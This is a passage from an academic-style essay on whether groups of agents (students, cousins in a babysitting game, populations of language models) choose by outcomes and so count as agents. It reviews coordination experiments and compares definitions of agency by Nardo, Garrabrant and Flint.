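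If many groups never settle, one could say that a group accepts whatever its members' learning leads to, whether that is a single profile or a cycle. Papadimitriou and Piliouras have proposed something similar as the meaning of a game. In Shapley's game, this lets the pair pass the outcome-based test, because the cycle includes every profile in which somebody wins and none in which they tie. It does not help Angelica and Tommy pass. Under fictitious play, Angelica is soon awake every night, because that is her best reply to anything Tommy has done, and Tommy stays awake too once he has seen enough of this.

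## What groups of people and of language models do in coordination games

Economists have long studied how people play coordination games, in which players do well by matching their choices and can match in more than one way. More recently, researchers have had groups of language models play similar games. Most of these experiments show whether a group reaches a result that its members would rather avoid. They provide less evidence about whether the group has a single ranking of outcomes, and very little about whether it chooses based on outcomes at all.

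### The weakest link

In the best-known of these experiments, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, formed groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level that the whole group shares is an equilibrium, because going higher alone costs money without raising the minimum, and going one step lower alone saves 10 cents but loses 20 as the minimum falls.

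Seven groups played ten rounds each, and after every round the players learned only the lowest effort. In the first round almost a third of players chose 7, and hardly anyone chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest effort had fallen to 1 in every group. By the last round 72 per cent of players were choosing 1, and the groups had reached the equilibrium that is worst for everyone.

A little doubt about what the others will choose is enough to cause this. Suppose a player in a group of fifteen thinks each of the others will choose 7 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise. The chance that all fourteen others choose 7 is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. Choosing 7 then pays about 69 cents on average, while choosing 1 pays 70 cents for certain. With only one other player, choosing 7 would pay $1.24 on average. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental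 Results*, also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and notes that the traditional refinements of equilibrium do not explain it.

Small groups do much better, as one would expect from this arithmetic. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7. The economist Roberto Weber began with pairs and added newcomers slowly, letting them see how the group had played. Some of his groups still chose high efforts after growing to twelve people, which groups that start at that size usually fail to do.

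Communication also helps. In a two-player game with a safe equilibrium and a better but riskier one, Russell Cooper and colleagues found that players almost always chose the safe option when they could not communicate, but nearly always reached the better equilibrium when both could send a message first. Prices can also signal what players expect. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a related game in which payoffs depended on the group's middle effort instead of its lowest. The winning bids made sense only if the bidders expected the best equilibrium, and the winners then played it.

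So a group's size, history and means of communication all affect whether it ends up with a result that nobody wants. But the weakest-link game cannot show whether a group chooses by outcomes, because any two of its profiles differ in at least one player's pay. Suppose each player earned the same in two profiles whose lowest efforts were 2 and 5. The higher minimum would add 60 cents to each player's pay, so each player's effort would have to be 6 higher to cancel it out. The lowest effort would then be 8, not 5. The same argument works for any two different minimums, and if the minimums are equal, equal pay implies equal efforts. The groups therefore pass the outcome-based test trivially, as the prisoners do.

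### Language models in the same game

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, gave a version of this game to 41 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Ten agents running on the same model each chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds, and each earned twice the group's lowest effort minus its own effort. They ran the game 50 times per model in the standard set-up. Play was close to the best result 64 per cent of the time, which is far better than the large groups of students managed. The comparison is loose, though, because the models played fewer rounds and their training data may have included descriptions of the game.

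The same models did badly at sharing a common pool. Each of ten agents takes between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever is left triples and is split equally among them. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses 0.3 from its share of the pool. Each agent gets 10 if everyone takes 10, and 30 if everyone takes nothing. The models came close to the best result only 0.5 per cent of the time.

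A single agent that wanted the highest total payoff would do well in both games. These groups often reached the best result when it was an equilibrium but almost never when it was not, roughly as one would expect if members each looked after their own payoff. This is evidence that the groups were not pursuing the highest total payoff, though they could still have ranked outcomes in some other way.

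In Kumar and colleagues' games, larger models came closer to the best result, as did agents told to think about what the others might do. Telling agents to reason step by step made no difference. However, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when resources are limited. Results also depend on what the game demands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark on which language models coordinate well in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but most of them barely score in Hanabi, a card game that requires players to work out what their partners know.

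### A convention that nobody chose

In the weakest-link game, one equilibrium is better for everyone than the others. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game in which all the ways of matching are equally good. Twenty-four agents, all running on the same language model, meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees only its own last five meetings, and its instructions do not mention a wider population.

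With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15; with Llama 2, it took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed, and so did populations choosing among 26 letters. Every shared letter earns the same reward, so no agent would prefer a different convention. The population behaves as though it wanted a shared convention, although each agent is only trying to match its next partner.

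The surprising finding was that some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents seemed to have no favourite. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a version with only two letters, Q and M. At its first meeting, an agent running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. At its second meeting the figure was 48.7 per cent. By the third it was 56.3 per cent, and the lead grew from there. Two histories that are mirror images of each other show where the difference came from:

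| First meeting | Second meeting | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks M, partner picks Q | Agent picks Q, partner picks M | M 85%, Q 15% |
| Agent picks Q, partner picks M | Agent picks M, partner picks Q | Q 45%, M 55% |

An agent with no preference between the letters would treat these cases alike, and would pick Q 85 per cent of the time in the second. The group's members do have a bias, but it appears only after certain kinds of meeting, so members with no history do not show the bias that the group has. Learning an agent's choice rule requires testing the agent in more than one context.

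Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population for one model and convention to 67 per cent for another. In populations of Llama 3.1 agents, a convention of using Q collapsed without any such agents, while a convention of using M held.

The population keeps one letter and abandons the other, although the payoffs are the same whether everyone uses Q or everyone uses M. This resembles the failure that Nardo describes, but Nardo's claim is about groups whose members choose only by outcomes, and these agents do not. An agent that has seen only Q should expect to lose points by trying M. An agent whose partners have been evenly split should expect the same payoff from either letter, yet it favours M. As with the panel of judges who want to have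 voted for the winner, the members fail the test before the group does.

### Groups that hold a view their members lean against

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied opinions instead of names. Each group had 50 agents, all running the same model, that chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent learned what all the others currently supported and stated its own opinion. The agents had no memory and earned no points.

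Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion fitted the formula

*P* = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *h* is the agent's own leaning, and *β* is how strongly it follows the majority.

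When *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time. But if about 96 per cent of the group supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 4 per cent of the time, so the group stays where it is. With this value of *β*, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against whenever *h* is below about 0.27. If the leaning is stronger than that, the group always returns to the opinion its members favour.

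More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were in the range where a group can get stuck when the agents ran on Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 per cent on ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups on the wrong side, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. They also added 35 agents that never changed their minds to one group of 50, which kept the opinion those agents had pushed it into even after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

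These groups reach results that go against their members' leanings, as when the judges all prefer A but unanimously elect B. Calling such results "unwanted" is slightly too strong, since the agents have nothing at stake. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes debates in which agents abandoned correct answers, and a seven-agent task in which agents in denser networks agreed faster but were more likely to agree confidently on something false.

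The experiment also gives some evidence that no single ranking of the two opinions describes the group. The same group can settle on either opinion, depending on where it starts, and then resists pressure to change until that pressure reaches a tipping point, much as the committee keeps whichever pizza it has.

### Guessing a number together

The agents in these experiments do well by being alike, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which similarity is a handicap. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the total has to equal a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

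Suppose the target is 500 and ten agents each guess 60, for a total of 600. They hear "too high" and all drop to 40, which brings the total to 400. Then they hear "too low" and all go back up. To escape this cycle, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, one gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality, and one combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He then measured synergy, which is information that several things give together but not separately. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but both together do. One of his measures is

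*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is how far the group's total is from the target, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and *I* is how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. If *S* is positive, you learn more about the group's next error from its current error than from the agents' guesses, even after adding up what you learn from each guess separately.

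After correcting for statistical bias, Riedl found positive synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed the usual significance test individually, and 5 per cent would pass by chance if there were no synergy. On another measure, the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had instructions to think about one another. Agents in that condition also took on the most distinct roles.

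The groups' success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy (information that several agents' guesses share), but neither alone predicted success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a way to test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. It is a good test of those claims, but a group can have synergy without having a goal, as the two coins do.

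The guessing task also could not have produced a failure like the cousins'. Many combinations of guesses add up to the same total, but every combination that hits the target is an equilibrium. If the group misses, any one agent could correct the total by changing its own guess, provided the rules allow a large enough change. A group of agents who all want to hit the target would therefore accept every hit and reject every miss, as choosing by outcomes requires.

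### New abilities and new goals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish between the capabilities and the goals that may emerge in a group. A termite colony has a capability that its members lack, because only the colony can build a mound. The colony can also be described as having a goal, since saying that it is trying to build a mound helps predict what it will do, though it would be odd to say this of one termite. A group can have an emergent capability without an emergent goal, or the reverse. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each filter out unpopular posts or try to keep users engaged, but together shift users' political views in a consistent direction. They knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents when they wrote, and called the subject speculative.

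Riedl's experiment is mainly about capabilities. Testing for a goal involves observing what a group does when its circumstances change, such as prices in the household spending data or voters' preferences in the simulated countries of Jørgensen and colleagues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a similar method on a single agent navigating a grid. Rearranging the grid without making the task harder did not affect the agent's performance, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals distracted it. A test for groups could also change details that should not matter to a group pursuing the outcome.

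### A direct test

Two strategy profiles can have the same outcome even though only one is an equilibrium. None of these experiments compares two such profiles in a group whose members choose actions based on outcomes, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

In 1990, Van Huyck and colleagues ran a version of their game in which effort was free, so pay depended only on the group's lowest effort. If one person chooses 1 and the rest choose 7, that person can raise everyone's pay by switching to 7, but if two people choose 1, neither can do this alone. Everyone earns 80 cents in both cases. The players learned only the lowest effort, so they could not tell the two cases apart, and most of them chose 7 because effort was free.

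The babysitting game would make a better test. Sleeping and waking would need neutral names, and the points would be worth money. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Each participant first plays alone, as Angelica or as Tommy, against a fixed choice, with a real person receiving the other child's payoff. Some people will refuse to take the second cookie. This shows that they care about more than their own points, so the payoffs in the game are not really theirs. Some rounds should offer two options with the same payoffs, to find people who favour one option regardless of what it leads to.
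2. The experimenter then pairs up the participants who chose only by their own points, and starts half of the pairs with both asleep and half with both awake.
3. Both players say in private whether they would change their choice if they were the only one allowed to. The experimenter picks one of them at random and carries out that player's answer. The pair accepts the starting profile if neither player wants to change.
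4. New pairs play the version in which the sleeping child can steal. If pairs still leave the same profile as before, the reason is probably something about the options themselves, not who can gain by moving.

A third group of participants would each choose for both children, with pay that depends on the children's total. The predictions are:

| Who chooses | Start with both asleep | Start with both awake |
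|---|---|---|
| Two people, each for their own points | Angelica changes | Nobody changes |
| One person, for the total | No reason to change | No reason to change |
| Two copies who expect to choose alike | No reason to change | No reason to change |

The test can also measure how far a pair is from choosing by outcomes. If each child gets a bonus *t* when both sleep, someone choosing for the total should prefer both sleeping to every other profile as soon as *t* is above zero. Angelica, choosing for herself, will wake up as long as 1 + *t* is less than 2, so separate players need a bonus of at least one point to accept both sleeping.

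We would learn little from confirming that strangers who care only about their own points behave as the first row predicts. A more informative experiment would let some pairs talk first, let others make promises, give others enforceable contracts, and measure how far the bonus they need falls in each case. Language models would make this easy, because an experimenter can start the same model from the same state thousands of times. But two agents running on the same model might expect to choose alike, as in the last row, so the experiment should also pair different models.

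## Whether agency can be defined by outcomes

An experiment like this could show that a pair of people does not choose by outcomes. Whether the pair is an agent would still depend on how we define an agent. Nardo argues that the definition should not require choosing by outcomes. This argument relies on both the babysitting game and a premise about definitions. Someone could accept every calculation about Angelica and Tommy and still reject that premise.

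### The argument from composition

*Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* considers several ways of defining an optimiser, which is Nardo's word for an agent described only by how it chooses. The test for each definition is whether two optimisers who choose separately always make up another optimiser. Three natural definitions fail it:

- Suppose every agent has a utility function, or at least a ranking of outcomes. Row and Column each have one, but the two versions of their game show that the pair has none.
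- Suppose we describe an agent by the outcomes it accepts in each context. The cousins accept 1, 1 when both are awake. Both sleeping also leads to 1, 1, and they reject it, so no list of accepted outcomes describes what they do.
- Suppose an agent always accepts at least one option. The players in matching pennies accept nothing, unless they can randomise.

A choice rule has the type (X → R) → P(X), where X is the set of options and R is the set of outcomes. It takes a context, which is a function from options to outcomes, and returns a set of options, which may be empty. When two agents have choice rules of this type, their joint choice rule also has this type, with profiles (one option for each agent) as its options.

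If we describe a group by its joint choice rule, anything proved about a single chooser also applies to the group, and the group can enter a larger game as one player. Suppose the cousins' grandmother is deciding whether to stay up. From the children's joint choice rule, she can predict that both will wake, because Angelica would not stay asleep. If she knew only which outcomes they accept, she would have to prepare for both sleeping or both waking, since each gives payoffs of 1, 1.

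### Garrabrant's type

Nardo's type extends (A → B) → A, a type that the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed for agents. A stands for actions and B for their consequences. The inner arrow maps each action to the consequence it would have, and the outer arrow means that the agent acts because of this mapping. Picking the best action has this type, since it takes a function from actions to consequences and returns an action.

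An agent of this type has to ignore some differences between contexts. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are four contexts, so the agent must take the same action in at least two of them.

Garrabrant also noticed that two such agents create a loop, because each agent's action depends on a context that the other's action helps determine. The loop has no solution in matching pennies and two solutions in Regan's two-button game. A type that returns exactly one action cannot describe either pair, but one that returns a set of options can, because the set may be empty or have several members.

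### A utility function as something to discover

On Nardo's view, having a utility function is a further fact about an agent, which we have to discover. Suppose the outcomes are states of the world, such as a number of paper clips, and a robot's choice rule specifies what it accepts in each context. The robot has a utility function *v* if its rule is, at least approximately, to accept the options *x* with the highest *v*(*p*(*x*)) in every context *p*. An experimenter could check this by putting robots in different contexts, and would find that only some of them have such a function.

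If a robot maximises, its choices do not fix the scale of *v*, but the scale can matter for other choosers. Suppose a robot accepts any option within one point of the best. If two options are worth 10 and 9.2, it accepts both, but if we double the values to 20 and 18.4, it accepts only the first.

Nardo has another reason for starting from choice rules, unrelated to groups. A neural network does not maximise anything when training begins. If training turns it into a maximiser, this probably happens gradually, and a theory of the process must be able to describe the network before it becomes one. A theory that starts by giving every agent a utility function can describe the network only after that.

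This is a good argument for studying choice rules, but a weaker one for calling everything that has a choice rule an agent, since we could study the half-trained network without deciding whether it is an agent yet.

### Must a definition cover combinations?

Two odd numbers add up to an even number, but that doesn't mean odd numbers are badly defined. Mathematicians do addition with all the whole numbers and call only some of them "odd". In the same way, game theorists could do their calculations with choice rules and reserve "agent" for choosers that meet some further condition. If two agents then combine into something that isn't an agent, we have learned something about the combination. List and Pettit would expect the cousins to combine into a non-agent, since the cousins have no way of forming an aim together.

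Jørgensen and colleagues mention a view, held by Marvin Minsky among others, that an individual mind consists of smaller agents. If this is right, there may be no special level at which agency belongs, and a definition that excluded all combinations of agents would exclude people. But defining agency as choosing by outcomes doesn't exclude all combinations. A group that maximises its total payoff meets this definition, and so does a group whose members do not affect one another's payoffs. The argument from composition depends on the stronger premise that every combination of agents is an agent, and the fact that people have parts does not support that premise.

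The argument also depends on how the members combine. Under the joint choice rule, two people who each choose based on outcomes form a pair that does not. If the same two people sign a contract to maximise their total payoff, the pair does choose based on outcomes. The claim that "two such agents may fail to form another" is therefore true of people who choose separately, and it is hardly a flaw in a definition that it gives a different answer when they choose together.

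Combining choice rules always produces another choice rule, because any procedure that takes a game and returns a set of profiles is a choice rule for the group. When a reader objected that this result is trivial, Nardo agreed that it is trivial mathematically but said that it still motivates the definition. That seems right as a reason for using choice rules as convenient building blocks, but it does not show that they are agents.

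### What the wide definition lets in

A rule that returns the same option in every context is a choice rule. A rock follows one, and so does a machine that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Nardo accepts this and treats such things as degenerate agents, which is useful in calculations. For example, if Row maximises and Column is the machine, the joint rule gives (defect, cooperate), which is the right prediction.

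Defining agency as having a choice rule excludes almost nothing, which is the same fault that led people to reject unrestricted redescription. We can test a particular choice rule by watching for a choice outside the set it returns, but if we know only that something has some choice rule, we can predict very little about what it will do.

Closure under combination doesn't actually require us to let the rock in. Consider a modest condition on a choice rule, that when every option leads to the same outcome, it accepts all of them or none. The rock fails, because it accepts only one option even when nothing depends on it. Every outcome-based rule passes, and the condition survives when members choose separately:

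1. Suppose every profile in a game leads to the same outcome. Then each member, with the others' choices fixed, also faces options that all lead to that outcome.
2. If each member's rule meets the condition, each member accepts all of their options or none.
3. If every member accepts all, the group accepts every profile. If any member accepts none, the group accepts no profile.

So there is a class of choosers that includes Angelica, Tommy and the two of them as a pair, along with any other combination of its members, but excludes the rock. Someone who shares Nardo's premise about combinations can adopt this class and avoid the premise's worst consequences.

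The condition still excludes the judge who wants to have voted for the winner, because she insists on voting for A when A is certain to win. Yet she is surely an agent. We could include her by counting her vote as part of the outcome, but then we would again need a rule about which details may count. The condition also admits a chooser that accepts everything in every context. Jørgensen and colleagues, whose definition admits similar cases as trivial agents, point out that calling such a thing an agent leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either.

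### Systems that tend towards a target

The definitions so far concern what a chooser accepts. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines an optimising system by where a physical system ends up. Such a system tends to move from any state in a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program still arrives at about 1.414. Another is a team of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, materials and a plan. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the team rebuilds it in the morning. A ball rolling around in a valley is a weaker example, since a barrier on the slope can stop it.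 Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

A rock on a beach does not qualify, because it tends to stay a rock but does not move towards being one from a wider range of states. Flint excludes a bottle cap for the same reason. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but water already outside has no tendency to go back in.

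Flint does not require any part of the system to do the optimising. A growing tree reaches its full size despite losing branches, and we cannot single out a part of it that is in charge. This makes the account easy to apply to groups. Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma every night, and each occasionally switches to whichever move would have given a better result the night before. Wherever they start, both end up defecting. If someone persuades one of them to cooperate for a night, they soon return to defecting. The pair is an optimising system whose target is mutual defection, although both prefer mutual cooperation. The team in the chamber also has a target, but its members share it.

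A group can thus be directed at a result that none of its members pursues. The direction comes from how its members respond to each other. The prisoners' as-if goal rises with every such response, so they cannot keep cycling through the same choices.

Flint's account applies only to processes that take time. Two prisoners who choose once, in separate cells, do not move from one state to another, so they have no tendency toward any particular state (unless we count their thinking as the process). The same is true of a committee that votes once and a program that solves an equation in one step.

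The essay *Defining optimization* raises two further difficulties. The first is that, whatever a system does, one could say afterwards that the result was its target. Flint's account avoids the first difficulty because a real target must attract the system from many starting points. The second is that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and many systems with an attractor, such as a ball rolling downhill, are neither.

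But Flint would not call the ball an agent. The essay presents optimising systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents. A tree belongs only to the wider class, while a robot that carries a ball to a chosen place belongs to both. The robot is also easy to redirect, since changing a few numbers in its memory gives it a new destination, whereas redirecting the ball requires reshaping the valley. Kenton and colleagues call their test largely consistent with the informal accounts of Dennett, Flint and Garrabrant, but it is narrower than Flint's class because it excludes the ball, which has no policy to adapt.

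### The definitions compared

The table shows five definitions applied to four groups. Outcomes are payoffs, except for the actor and critic, where the outcome is the chance of reward. The prisoners also play the version with the lopsided outcomes swapped. For the fourth definition, members adjust their choices over time. The critic correctly predicts the reward from both buttons, except where noted in the table.

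| Is the group an agent if an agent is ... | Prisoner's dilemma | Babysitting game | Matching pennies | Actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **single-ranking** | No. It ends at 1, 1 in one version and 3, 3 in the other. | No. It accepts one profile worth 1, 1 and rejects the other. | No. A ranking would put some outcome on top, but the pair accepts nothing. | Yes. A higher chance of reward always ranks higher. |
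| **outcome-based** | Yes. No two profiles share an outcome. | No, for the same reason as above. | Yes, because it rejects everything. No, if players can randomise. | Yes. It accepts either of two buttons that are equally likely to pay. |
| **anything with a choice rule** | Yes. It accepts both defecting. | Yes. It accepts both being awake. | Yes. It accepts the empty set. | Yes. It accepts whichever button has the highest predicted reward. |
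| **a system that tends towards target states** | Yes. Every profile leads to mutual defection. | Yes. Every profile leads to both being awake. | No. Play goes round all four profiles. | Yes, if the actor keeps trying both buttons so that the critic can learn. |
| **best predicted as one agent** | No. No fixed goal about payoffs fits both versions. | No. Such a goal can't separate the two profiles worth 1, 1. | No. No goal predicts better than chance. | Yes. One reward maximiser would press the same buttons. |

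The prisoners' "yes" in the second row shows only that they pass in the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who each maximise their own payoff follow the same joint choice rule in every game, so the prisoners follow the same rule as the cousins, Angelica and Tommy. The rule passes in the prisoner's dilemma only because that game doesn't test it. When the bonus is added, so that mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoffs, the prisoners fail. If an agent has to choose by outcomes in every game, the prisoners are no more an agent than Angelica and Tommy are.

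The pair playing matching pennies scores 0 on the last definition, MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is lower than either the cousins or the prisoners. When both players toss fair coins, each of the four profiles comes up a quarter of the time. Whatever goal we assume the pair has, the best prediction we can make is a quarter for each profile, which we would also predict without assuming a goal.

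The result in the fourth row depends more on the details. If the two players in matching pennies respond to each other's last move, they visit every profile, so they have no target, because the set of states they end up in is no smaller than the set they could have started from. The players in Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors end up in only six of the nine profiles, so they have a target, though not a very small one. If the players in matching pennies instead learn from all of each other's past moves, an observer would find a target by describing them by how often each shows heads, rather than by individual profiles.

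The actor and critic together pass every test, but only if we count just the button press as the system's choice. Suppose we also count the critic's prediction, and compare two profiles in which the actor presses the right-hand button. The chance of reward is 0.62 in both, but the critic predicts 0.62 in the first and 0.70 in the second. The joint choice rule accepts only the first, because in the second the critic could do better by correcting its prediction. On this description, the system no longer chooses by the chance of reward.

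It seems more natural to say that the system chooses a button and that the predictions are part of how it chooses. Saying the same about the cousins does not help. Even if their sleeping and waking is how the pair divides up the cookies, the pair still accepts one way of dividing them equally and rejects another.

The prisoners and the cousins count as groups that pursue outcomes under Flint's account but not under the predictive one. Flint's test is whether the group returns to the same outcome after a disturbance, such as one prisoner cooperating for a night. The predictive test also involves changing what the choices lead to, and the prisoners then move toward a different outcome.

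Whether the predictive test or Flint's account matters more depends on why one is asking. Jørgensen and colleagues, writing about AI safety, mention that competition can lead individually rational AI agents to exhaust a shared resource quickly. Suppose such a group drains the resource again each time somebody refills it. The group need not rank an empty resource as the best outcome, and it may stop as soon as somebody changes the payoffs. The predictive test can reveal that changing the payoffs will stop the draining, which anyone who wants to stop it needs to know. Flint's account is more useful to someone who can't change the payoffs, because it implies that refilling the resource will not be enough.
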